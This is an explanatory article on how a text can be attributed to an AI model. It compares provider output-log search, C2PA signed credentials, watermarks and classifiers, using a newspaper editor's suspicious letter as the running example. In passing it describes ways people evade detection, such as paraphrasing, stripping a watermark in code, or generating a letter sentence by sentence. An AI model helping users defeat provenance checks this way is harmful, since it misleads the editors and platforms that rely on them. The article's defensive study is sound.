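# Attributing text to an AI model: searching records of what was generated versus analysing the text itself

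## What it means to attribute a text to an AI model

Attributing a text to an AI model means establishing from evidence that a language model produced its wording, and sometimes also which model did so and at whose request. The evidence can be a record made when the model generated the text, such as a copy in a company's files or a signed note inside a document. It can also be in the text itself, as patterns of word choice that a program can measure.

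Suppose a newspaper editor receives a letter for publication that reads a little too smoothly to her. It is 150 words long, or about 200 tokens (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). She could be trying to prove any of three claims. The weakest, which I will call the AI claim, is that some AI model wrote the letter.

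## What it means to attribute a text to an AI model

Attributing a text to an AI model means using evidence to establish that a language model produced its wording, and sometimes which model and at whose request. Teachers, publishers, courts and online platforms all have reasons to do this. Some of the evidence is a record made when the model generated the text, such as a copy in a company's files or a signed note inside a document. The rest is patterns of word choice in the text itself, which a program can measure.

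Suppose a newspaper editor receives a letter for publication that reads a little too smoothly to her. It is 150 words long, or about 200 tokens (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). She could be trying to prove any of three claims. The weakest is the AI claim, that some AI model wrote the letter. The provider claim is stronger and names the company whose model wrote it. A provider is a company that runs a model and serves its outputs to users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The account claim is the strongest and identifies the customer who asked for the text.

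If a provider can show that a certain account requested the letter, it has also shown that its model wrote the letter, and therefore that an AI model did. The reverse doesn't hold, because showing that an AI model wrote the letter doesn't identify the provider or the account. If Google ruled out all its Gemini models, the letter might still have come from ChatGPT, and the editor would have to rule out every existing model to refute the claim that an AI wrote it. Even identifying the account doesn't identify a person, since colleagues share accounts and whoever requested the letter may not be the one who signed and sent it.

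The AI claim matters most to most editors because their rules depend on it. When the journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers in August 2026, none of the opinion editors who replied would accept AI-written op-eds (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The Denver Post already screens its letters with a detector, and its editorial pages editor is certain that the paper has unknowingly published AI material. The provider and account claims matter when someone has to be held responsible for a text, for instance if forty letters under forty names turn out to share a source. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) gives legal liability as a reason to care which model produced something.

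### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the user's request and everything it has produced so far, and it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) set out in their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score ℓ(i), its probability is

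p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. (It can also take the top-scoring token every time, but chatbots usually leave some room for chance.)

*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", but is very unlikely to be "sugary". Suppose these three words are the whole vocabulary and have invented scores of 3, 2.5 and −2. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities of 62.0% for "overcast", 37.6% for "grey" and 0.4% for "sugary". A random number then determines which word is chosen, and either of the likely words would suit the reader equally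 well.

A 200-token letter involves many such random choices, so giving a model the same request twice will rarely produce the same letter. The editor therefore cannot test her suspicion by guessing the request and checking whether a chatbot returns her letter. To watermark its text, a provider replaces the ordinary random numbers behind these choices with ones that depend on a secret key, and can later check whether the word choices fit the key. A model also mostly draws words it rates as likely, so its text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human writing, and classifiers use this difference.

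Some passages leave a model no choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" only one word is correct, and Anthropic says its watermark has nothing to act on there. In Srinivasan's ranking of kinds of text, a children's story offers many choices, correct computer code fewer, and a recitation of the Declaration of Independence none. A letter to the editor offers about as much choice as a children's story, except in its names, dates and quotations.

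### Four ways to check

The four main methods use different evidence. In a log search, the provider looks for the letter, or something close to it, in its output log, the stored copy of the texts its models have generated. A content credential is signed metadata that travels with a file and records how the file was made, usually in a format called C2PA, after the industry coalition that maintains it. Watermark detection checks the letter for the keyed pattern in its word choices. A text classifier judges the letter from its wording alone.

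| Method | What it compares the text with | Who holds that | Claims it can reach | Does it need the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | Stored outputs | The provider | AI, provider, and account if the log records user IDs | Yes, to keep the log and to search it |
| Content credential | A signed statement attached to the file | Whoever has the file | AI and provider; account only if the statement includes it | Yes, to sign; usually not to read |
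| Watermark | The word choices that a secret key would favour | The provider, or a party it trusts with the key | AI and provider; account only if the pattern encodes a user | Yes, to mark; usually also to check |
| Text classifier | Patterns typical of AI and human writing | The company or researchers who built the classifier | AI; at most a guess at the provider | No |

The account claim depends on what a provider decides to record. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes output logs that store a user ID and the time of generation with each text. It also covers "multi-bit" watermarks, which can carry a longer message than yes or no, and which researchers have used to encode the user who made the request. Providers need not do this. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key would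 let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat, so a positive test for Claude's watermark doesn't support the account claim.

The last column matters most to the editor when the letter arrives. Ghosal and colleagues divide detectors into "prepared" and "post-hoc" ones, and put watermarks and log search in the prepared group because somebody has to act before or while the model writes. Credentials belong there too. If the provider neither logged nor watermarked the letter when its model generated it, the editor cannot add either later and has only the classifier. She also has to ask each provider separately, since each can check only for its own models, and they do not all mark the same things. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to watermark text while OpenAI was focusing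 mainly on images and audio. A letter without a watermark may come from a person, or from a model whose provider does not mark text.

### AI-written and AI-edited

For many letters, whether AI wrote them is not a yes-or-no question. One person might type "write 150 words against the new bus lanes" into a model and send in the result. Another might draft the letter herself and ask a model to fix the commas. It is reasonable to call a text AI-written when the model composed it, and AI-edited when a person composed it and the model changed it. Many common uses fall between the two, such as asking a model to shorten a draft, reorder it, or translate it from the writer's first language.

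Newspapers differ on how much AI help they allow contributors. USA Today permits only basic spelling and grammar checks, Abu-Fadel reports, while the Los Angeles Times permits AI for research but no generated text. Helen Jung of The Oregonian pointed out that newspapers already run op-eds that communications staff write for executives and officials. She would find it hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their prose with a model, but she would not accept a model drafting the piece or supplying the argument. The Wall Street Journal went further in August 2026, when its editorial page editor defended an op-ed that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller had acknowledged using AI to write. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that the editor cared whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the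 standing to make it.

None of the four methods can determine whose ideas a text contains, because they all work on its words. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so Anthropic expects the translation to carry a watermark, even though every idea in it may be the original writer's. Someone can also rewrite a model's argument in their own words, in which case the wording is human but the reasoning is the model's.

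Attribution is harder when a model only proofread a text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text can carry a mark when Claude only proofread or translated it, while the company's explainer says that a light proofread may leave too few of the model's own words for the mark to be detected. Both can be true, since the result depends on how many words the model replaced and how long the text is. Anthropic says the test cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this" in either case.

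Log search has a similar problem. If the letter-writer pasted in her draft and the model returned it with two commas moved, the output log contains a text almost identical to the letter, just as it would if the model had composed the letter from scratch. The provider could tell the two cases apart only if it had also kept what she typed. A match in the log proves that the model output those words, but not that they originated with it.

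Classifier results raise the same problem, with less evidence to resolve it. Albergotti ran 310 recent guest pieces from three leading newspapers through Pangram, a commercial classifier, which labelled an essay by a university provost as 100% AI-written. The provost replied that the thinking was his own, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the newspaper had then edited the piece several times. His account might be accurate and the label still defensible, depending on how much the refining involved. In other disputes, the label and the author's account conflict directly. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, December 2026) describes an opinion essay of which Pangram attributed more than 70% to AI, though its author denies having used AI to write it. A classifier's operator has no record of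 how an essay was written, so the score alone cannot settle who is right.

### Models that nobody watches

Three of the four methods assume that a provider is involved, which need not be true of an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing the output. Puccetti lists nine of the most widely used chat systems as of October 2025, and six of them, including Mistral and DeepSeek, had openly available weights.

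Whether a provider can log a text depends on who runs the model. DeepSeek serves its models through its own chat site, where, like any other provider, it could in principle log and search what it generates. If the letter-writer downloads the same model and runs it on her own computer, the text never reaches DeepSeek's servers, so no company log holds it. A watermark is also unlikely to survive if the user does not want one, because the software around the model normally adds it, and Srinivasan notes that removing a few lines of code can switch it off. Researchers have tried to build the pattern into the model's parameters, an approach that Puccetti calls structural marking, but further training can undo it.

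So every provider could truthfully tell the editor that it did not generate the letter, even if a model wrote it. In that situation, only a classifier can provide evidence on the AI claim. The provider and account claims both fail because no provider was involved.

### Two kinds of error

Most of these methods compare a score with a threshold. Ghosal and colleagues describe the general form, in which a detector computes a score for the text and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Searching logs for near matches works the same way, with similarity as the score. Credentials are the exception, since a signature is either valid or invalid.

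Whatever the threshold, a method will miss some AI-generated texts and wrongly flag some human-written ones, and each kind of mistake needs its own measure. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the method correctly flags. A tool that catches 800 of 1,000 AI-generated letters has a detection rate of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the method wrongly flags. A tool with a false positive rate of 1% flags 10 of every 1,000 human-written letters.

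The detection rate and the false positive rate mean little without each other. A program that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Raising the threshold for flagging a text produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text, so researchers commonly fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report the detection rate at that setting. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the use. Srinivasan doubts that it is for education or spam filtering, and Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false positive per million human texts.

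Overall accuracy, the figure often quoted in advertisements, can hide all of this. Srinivasan uses spam as an example, and the same reasoning applies to the letters page. If one letter in a hundred is AI-generated, a program that never flags anything is useless even though it is right 99% of the time.

Both rates also depend on how the testers classify the edited letters. If the tool flags the correspondent who wrote her own letter and had a model tidy it, that could be a correct detection under USA Today's rule, but an editor who objects only to machine-made arguments would call it a false positive. A published error rate is therefore of little use to the editor until she knows how the testers classified such texts. Neither rate gives her the probability that a flagged letter is AI-generated, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-generated texts among all those she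 checks.

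## Searching a provider's log of past outputs

If a chatbot wrote the editor's letter, the company that runs the chatbot may still have a copy, and she can ask the company to search for it.

The simplest search is for the same words in the same order. It finds a single copied paragraph as easily as a whole letter pasted in unchanged. But senders often cut a sentence, add the name of their street, or use a second program to reword the letter, and an exact search then finds only a few unchanged fragments or nothing.

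Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers search their logs for outputs that resemble a text, rather than only for exact matches. Few methods have followed in the three years since. When Puccetti summarised the established techniques for the European Commission in January 2026, this was the only one listed under logging.

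The provider first stores every text that its models generate. An encoder, a program that turns a text of any length into a list of numbers, then produces one list for each stored text. When someone submits a questioned text, the encoder converts that too, and the software compares it with every entry in the log. If y′ is the list for the questioned text and y(i) the list for the i-th stored text, then

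score = max over i of (y′ · y(i)) / (|y′| |y(i)|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software keeps only the highest value and flags the questioned text if that value exceeds a threshold the provider chooses. An unaltered letter scores 1. Rewording lowers the score, so catching heavily reworded letters takes a low threshold, which also produces more false positives.

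When a provider searches its log for a text, only the best match counts. Song and Shahabi (2025) define attribution formally by the same rule in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*. They imagine a complete record of every prompt and response, called a ledger, and treat a text as attributable to the provider if it is attributable to at least one exchange in the ledger. They use this as the ideal against which to judge watermarks. In a real log, the rule means that every output the provider adds gives a human-written text one more chance of a false match.

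### Matching words and matching meaning

Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of measuring resemblance. One was BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query. For a questioned text q and a stored text d,

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t,d) · (k + 1) / (f(t,d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d|/L)).

The sum runs over the words t in q. The count f(t,d) is how often t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, L is the average length of a stored text, and k and b are constants that an engineer sets. The factor idf(t) is larger when fewer stored texts contain t. If the letter opposes new bus lanes on Harcourt Street, "the" adds next to nothing to the score, "bus" adds a little and "Harcourt" adds a lot. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the length term keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

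BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so they are hard to compare with a threshold. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to pick the closest stored text, then scored that pair from 0 to 1 by word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. If a 150-word letter shares 120 words with a stored text of 170 words, the pair scores 240/320, or 0.75.

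The alternative was embedding search, which uses the cosine formula above. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers chose P-SP, a network trained on a large collection of paraphrases, and checked it on novels that several translators had each translated into English. Two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, and random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09.

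In tests by Krishna and colleagues, BM25, which matches words, found reworded text more often than embedding search, which compares meaning, even though rewording changes the words and keeps the meaning. They collected 3,000 answers of about 300 tokens from each of three language models to the same open-ended questions, then reworded them with their own paraphrasing model at its most aggressive setting. With only GPT-2's answers in the log, BM25 caught 97.8% of the reworded GPT-2 answers and embedding search caught 87.7%, both at a 1% false positive rate. When the log held all 9,000 answers, BM25 fell to 95.2% and embedding search to 75.4%.

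The gap probably arises because BM25 matches words rather than meaning. In the pooled log, each question has three answers that say roughly the same thing, and a human answer to the question says roughly the same thing too. Embeddings place all of these close together, so the threshold must be high to keep the human answers out, and many reworded answers then fall below it. Names, figures and technical words often survive rewording, and BM25 gives those the most weight. This explanation doesn't fit every case. For GPT-3.5's answers, embedding search did almost as well with pooling (84.6%) as without it (85.1%), but BM25 still led by more than ten points.

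Letters about a local controversy resemble the pooled log. People who object to the bus lanes make the same few points, so a letter that a resident wrote unaided may be close in meaning to many other texts, which favours BM25. But the comparison used one embedding model from 2022 and an off-the-shelf version of BM25, neither adapted to the task, and Krishna and colleagues noted that the best search systems combine both kinds of signal.

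### The 15-million-text test

Krishna and colleagues called their 9,000-text log a toy, because a popular service may answer millions of requests a day. To test larger logs, they used passages that an earlier project had generated with T5-XXL, a Google language model. There were 15 million in the style of books from Project Gutenberg, the free e-book library, and 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. They dropped passages under 50 tokens, reworded 2,000 of the rest, and searched for the originals in logs of increasing size. At each size they set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

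| Log | Detection rate with 1 million texts | Detection rate with 15 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

These figures are for BM25, which outperformed embedding search throughout. The Wikipedia result deserves at least as much attention as the one-point loss on Gutenberg, which Krishna and colleagues emphasized most when they described the results as encouraging. Encyclopedia entries follow set patterns and share a lot of vocabulary, as do cover letters, product descriptions and complaints to the council, which a real log must contain in great numbers.

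In a separate experiment they shortened the questioned texts and searched a log of two million outputs. With 20-token queries, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the reworded passages. The detection rate rose steeply as queries got longer and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The editor's letter, at 200 tokens, is long enough to avoid this problem, but a one-line comment under an article is not.

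The models in these tests are long out of date, but this matters less than it would for a classifier, because a search compares the text with stored outputs and does not depend on how human the model's prose sounds. The more serious doubt is whether search would still work on a log as large as a provider's, which outsiders cannot easily test. Krishna and colleagues estimated that collecting a billion ChatGPT answers at 2023 prices would have cost about $1 million and taken a long time, so a test on that scale probably needed a provider's private data.

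### How false matches grow with the log

Some arithmetic shows why a billion texts might be a different matter from 15 million. Suppose that a human-written letter has the same small chance p of a false match with each stored text, and that these chances are independent. With N texts in the log, the chance of at least one false match is

F(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A threshold that gives F = 1% when N is 15 million implies that p is about 0.67 in a billion. If the log grows a hundredfold to 1.5 billion outputs and the threshold stays the same, the chance that a human-written letter falsely matches at least one of them rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A log that size is plausible, since Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at two billion visits a month in 2023.

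| Texts searched | For example | Human-written letters that match something |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One customer's history | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| 15 million | The log in the 2023 test | 1% |
| 150 million | Three days at a service that generates 1.5 billion texts a month | 9.6% |
| 1.5 billion | A month at that service | 63% |

Treating texts as independent is a crude assumption, because they cluster around popular subjects. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this clustering in training data in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They computed embeddings for some 190 million educational web pages, drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million, and recorded how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. Up to about a million pages, the similarities followed the curve expected if the pages were evenly scattered. Beyond ten million, the nearest neighbours were much closer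 than that curve predicted. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, the same departure appeared at about a tenth of the sample size, and a provider's log consists entirely of synthetic text.

With crowding, the risk of a false match varies from letter to letter. A letter about bus lanes has thousands of near neighbours in the log, while one about a rare beetle may have none in a log of any size. This variation brings the average false positive rate below 63%. If, at the extreme, 1% of human letters were boilerplate that would match in any log and the other 99% never matched, the rate would stay at 1% however large the log became. So 63% is a ceiling for the average letter, but only if the added texts are of the same kind as the first 15 million. They might not be, because residents will ask chatbots about the bus lanes in the week the council announces them, and the log will fill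 with bus-lane letters just when the editor submits hers.

Krishna and colleagues anticipated some of this and gave two reasons for optimism. Longer texts have more room to diverge, and the search compares a letter with only one stored text at a time. A thousand stored letters may together cover everything a resident says about the bus lanes without any one of them being close to the resident's letter. Both reasons seem right for a letter with some particular detail in it, but weaker for one that strings together the usual complaints.

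The provider can also raise the threshold. To get back to a 1% false positive rate with 1.5 billion texts, it needs a threshold at which a false match with any one text is a hundred times less likely. To reach one false positive per million human texts, the target that Puccetti mentions for providers with heavy traffic, the chance has to fall a millionfold. A higher threshold misses more reworded letters. On the Wikipedia data, holding the false positive rate at 1% while the log grew fifteenfold lowered detection by 9.6 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, two more tenfold increases would leave a detection rate of roughly 64% for reworded text, though Kazdan and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it would. A threshold just below 1 still catches unaltered letters, and a word-for-word match between a 150-word letter and a stored text is almost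 never a coincidence, whatever the size of the log.

Searching fewer texts reduces false positives. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a teacher could limit a search to the days between setting an essay and collecting it. Similarly, if the letter replies to an article that appeared on Tuesday and it arrives on Friday, the editor can ask for a search of three days of the log. Under the independence assumption, that cuts the false positive rate from 63% to 9.6% at the same threshold, and the search will still find the text if the sender generated it in those three days. Searching a single account cuts the rate to almost zero, but the provider has to know which account to search, and the editor has only a name and perhaps an email address, either of which could be false.

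### What storage and searching cost

Krishna and colleagues estimated that a log of everything ChatGPT wrote in 2023 would need 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. They assumed 500 tokens of output for each of two billion monthly visits, or a trillion tokens a month, and allowed about five bytes per token.

Current volumes are far larger. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's figure for October 2026 as nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens over 30 days. At five bytes each, they would fill about 6,900 terabytes, nearly 1,400 times the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT.

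Much of that traffic is probably not new text. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) describes a similar surge on its platform, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. By November 2026, agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task, sent 79% of the platform's tokens. An agent may re-read its own work dozens or hundreds of times during a task, but a provider needs to log each piece of output only once. If, for illustration, a tenth of Alphabet's tokens were new output, a month of logs would take up about 690 terabytes. Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at over 100,000 terabytes, so a company of that size could store either amount.

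Embeddings take up additional storage. The model that Kazdan and colleagues used produces up to 768 numbers per text. At four bytes each, these take up about 3 kilobytes, three times as much as the editor's letter itself. The model can also produce shorter lists, down to 128 numbers, but nearest neighbours crowd together sooner with those.

Krishna and colleagues compared each query with every stored text, which took one second for 15 million texts on a 14-core processor. They estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT output this way would take 130 seconds on the same machine. The illustrative Alphabet log, with some 280 billion texts of 500 tokens each, would take about five hours, though many machines can share the work. A provider can also shorten the search by organising the log in advance so that each query is compared with only a small part of it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance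 Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a system that does this with a vector database, which arranges embeddings by similarity. Its search time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so each doubling adds only a small fixed amount. The system searches training data for the sources of generated code, but searching an output log is much the same engineering problem. Searching only part of a log can occasionally miss the closest match, and the 2023 detection rates don't include such misses because those searches were exhaustive.

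So the disks and processors look affordable, at least for a large provider, but accuracy is harder to achieve. With 280 billion entries and an unchanged threshold, the independence formula gives a false positive rate of practically 100%.

### Why a search can come up empty

A search of one provider's log cannot find a letter that came from a competitor or from an open-weight model, and it can miss letters that the provider's own models wrote, because the log is incomplete. Song and Shahabi point to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, which offers "zero data retention", meaning that OpenAI does not store those customers' prompts and responses. In 2023, as Krishna and colleagues noted, OpenAI kept a chat for 30 days after a user deleted it, so it could not have found a letter that the sender generated and deleted six weeks earlier. The right to erasure in European data protection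 law may leave more records missing, and Puccetti, in recommendations to the Commission, treats logging only as a possible complement to other methods. A search that finds no match therefore shows only that nothing in the records the provider still holds is close enough to the letter.

When a text is short and commonplace, a match in the log proves very little. Any large log contains "I am writing to express my concern" many times, and thousands of people have typed it without help. Song and Shahabi require that their ideal record almost never attribute to a provider any text that someone could have written down before the model ran. This excludes stock phrases, as well as text that someone planted in the log by telling a model to copy it. From this rule they derive a practical test, under which a match should rarely count if the model was very likely to produce those words anyway. By that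 test, a provider could fairly ignore a shared greeting and give weight to an unusual phrase. Some tasks allow so few possible answers that even a genuine match is weak evidence. If two people ask for a translation of the same sentence, they may get the same answer, and a human translator might have produced it as well.

Famous passages cause a similar error. Models can recite parts of their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and each recitation goes into the log. A letter that quotes the address at length would then match the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the training data and treat a passage found in both places as a quotation.

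A careful sender can also generate a letter one sentence at a time, so that each output is too short to match reliably. The provider can counter this by searching each prompt joined to its output, because the sender has to include the earlier sentences in the prompt to get the next one. This requires the provider to store users' prompts as well as its models' outputs.

Outsiders can build a small substitute for a log. *SEFD* (2024), a detection method for texts that arrive in sequence, starts with an ordinary AI-text detector. When the detector flags a text that resembles nothing in a stored pool, the software adds it to the pool, assuming that any reworded version must come later than the original. The editor could do the same with suspicious letters as they come in. If the classifier flagged one in March, she might recognise a disguised copy in April by its resemblance to the first, even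 if the classifier alone would have missed it. However, her pool would include the classifier's mistakes, and a match would show that two letters were alike but would not identify a provider.

### Starting from the account

Providers already use their logs to investigate misuse, but their investigators usually start with an account whose requests look suspicious and read what the models wrote for it, whereas the editor starts with a text and wants to know where it came from. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on accounts they have banned for scams, hacking and influence campaigns. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. It had noticed suspicious activity in September, spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them.

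Investigators who start from an account avoid most of the false-match problem because they already know who made the request and don't need a similarity score to identify the user. To check whether a letter in a newspaper came from the account, they compare it with perhaps a thousand stored texts instead of a billion, and the chance of a false match under the independence formula is about one in 1.5 million. They can also use the prompts and times to tell whether someone asked for a letter against bus lanes or pasted one in for proofreading.

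Some records of past outputs exist for reasons other than attribution. In 2023, for example, OpenAI kept deleted chats so that it could review them for abuse. Krishna and colleagues argued that a provider with such records could add a search service at little extra cost, and that the records would also help it in court if someone falsely claimed that its model had written something harmful. A search that found no match would be persuasive in court only if the provider could show that its log for the period was complete.

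The two approaches can be combined when there are several texts. Suppose the editor receives forty letters against the bus lanes under forty names, and the provider's log is so large that most human-written letters match something in it by accident. A single match would then be very weak evidence. But accidental matches should be scattered across unrelated customers, so if thirty-five of the letters match texts that one account generated on the same afternoon, chance is not a plausible explanation.

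## Checking signed credentials on a file or text

The editor can check a content credential herself, unlike a provider's log, because the record is stored in the file. Suppose the sender asked a chatbot to write the letter against the bus lanes, downloaded it as a PDF and sent that as an attachment. If the provider signs its PDFs, the file contains a statement of where it came from.

### How software makes a credential

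A credential is technically called a manifest. The chatbot's software builds it while producing the PDF, beginning with a set of statements called assertions. Every manifest needs at least two assertions, one listing the actions that software or people have performed on the file and one, called a "hard binding", tying the manifest to that exact file (C2PA, 2025).

The letter's list would have one entry. Based on a worked example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the entry would give the action as "created", with the time, the software's name and version, and a source type from a vocabulary used in the news industry. The type for something a model made from scratch is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other types cover human work that a model has enhanced, composites that include some AI material, and human edits. A provider can also add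 the model's name and the user's prompt.

The hard binding is a cryptographic hash, a number of fixed length that software computes from the file's bytes. With SHA-256, one of the algorithms that C2PA allows, it is

h = SHA-256(every byte of the PDF except the manifest).

The hash h excludes the manifest's own bytes because the manifest has to contain h. Changing one comma in the letter produces a completely different h, and the chance that two given files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10^77. False matches, which are a problem when searching a large log, are therefore not a concern here.

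Next the software writes a claim, which contains the hash of each assertion, and signs it with a private key that only the signer should have:

s = Sign(private key, claim).

Anyone with the matching public key can check that s is a valid signature for that claim. This one signature covers the claim, the assertions and the PDF, because the claim contains the assertions' hashes and one of the assertions contains the PDF's hash. If the sender changes the source type from AI to human, the assertion that records it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and he cannot sign a claim with the new hash without the private key.

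A public key doesn't identify anyone by itself, so the signer includes a certificate of the kind websites use, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. Checking software keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. C2PA set up an official list in January 2024 and now runs it through a conformance programme, which also covers the products that make and read credentials. The makers of these products sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that the products meet the specification and its security requirements.

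The software can also have an independent time-stamping authority confirm that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. This is better evidence than the time in the list of actions, which comes from the signer alone. It also makes the credential last longer, because a manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires.

### Checking the PDF

The editor opens the PDF in a program that reads credentials, which checks the signature, follows the certificate back to an authority, recomputes the PDF's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. C2PA grades the manifest at three levels. A "well-formed" manifest follows the format. A "valid" one also has a signature that verifies, from a certificate that was in force and not revoked. A "trusted" one also comes from a signer whose certificate leads back to an accepted authority. Comparing the hashes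 is a separate check on the file.

If every check passes, the editor can conclude that the named provider signed this exact PDF and labelled it as AI-generated. Unless someone has stolen or misused the provider's key, that is very strong evidence that the file is AI-generated and came from that provider. It still depends on the provider having labelled the file correctly because, as C2PA makes clear, the checks establish that a statement is intact and comes from a known signer, not that it is true.

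Even a correct credential, like a log match, may not show whether AI wrote a text or edited it. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the page for its public checker, says a credential means Claude may have made or processed the file. The C2PA format allows finer distinctions, since software can record that it "opened" an existing document instead of creating one. But if a resident pasted her draft into the chat box, the software received only a prompt and may be unable to tell her draft from her instructions. The credential doesn't support the account claim either, because Anthropic puts nothing in it that identifies the user.

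A second possible result is that the signature passes but the PDF's hash doesn't match. This means the provider signed the manifest for a file with different bytes. The sender may have rewritten a paragraph or corrected a date, or a mail system may have re-saved the PDF with no visible change. Someone could also have taken the manifest from another file. The editor therefore can't conclude that a model wrote the text she has, but she has good reason to ask the sender for the original file. If the signature fails, the manifest's statements may have changed since the provider signed them, and she should disregard them.

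A file can still pass the check after it has been edited. If the sender changes the closing paragraph in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add a second manifest with its own signature and list the chatbot's version as the "parent". The file's history then shows that a person edited a document that a model had made. This works only if every program used to edit the file adds its own manifest. C2PA acknowledges that provenance is sometimes incomplete, and that a checker may then have to rely on whoever signed most recently.

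When the signature is valid but the signer is unknown, the editor learns that the holder of some key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. She doesn't learn who signed it, because anyone can make a certificate with any company's name on it. The signer may be unknown for an innocent reason. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, customers who host Mistral's products themselves must sign generated content with their own certificates, which a checking program may not recognise. If a public relations agency regularly sends her signed letters, she can confirm its certificate by telephone and, if her program allows it, add the certificate to a private list, which C2PA compares to an address book.

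The last possibility, and for now surely the most common, is that the PDF has no credential. The editor can conclude very little from this, because the resident may have typed the letter in a word processor, the provider may not sign PDFs, or the credential may have been lost. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to lose one, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) adds resizing and ordinary uploads and downloads. Removing a credential takes no special skill, and many people will do it without knowing it was there.

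### Why chat text has nowhere to keep one

Someone who sends a newspaper a letter written by a chatbot usually copies the answer and pastes it into an email. No signed credential comes with it, because credentials are stored in a file's metadata and a chat window contains only the characters of the answer. Copying the words out of a signed PDF or scanning a printout also loses the credential. Puccetti considers credentials suitable for PDF, DOCX and HTML, but finds no practical way to attach them to the stream of short texts that a chatbot produces.

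C2PA lets a provider keep the manifest elsewhere, either in a separate file beside the text or on a server. But a pasted letter contains nothing to show the editor that such a manifest exists or where it is.

C2PA added a way to embed the manifest in the text itself in version 2.3 of its specification, released in December 2025, though that version still gives a .txt file as an example of where embedding may not be technically possible. The method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally follow a visible one and choose between its forms, such as the plain and coloured versions of an emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each byte of the manifest can become one invisible character.

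Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* does this in software. The program turns the manifest into a run of selectors, begins it with a short header that marks it as C2PA data, and puts the run at the end of the text after another invisible character. To check the letter, a program finds the run, decodes it and removes it. It then hashes the visible text and compares the result with the hash in the manifest, much as it would for a PDF. A second library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, first converts the text to a standard Unicode form, because an "é" can be either one character or an "e" plus an accent, and copying between programs may change one form to the other.

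The invisible manifest can be much longer than the letter it is attached to. An example in C2PA's specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for the manifest. Encoded as variation selectors, one per byte, it would add 4,213 characters to a letter of roughly 900. Each selector takes three or four bytes to store, so the letter would grow from under one kilobyte to about 17. A web form that accepts 2,000 characters would reject the letter or cut off the end and ruin the manifest.

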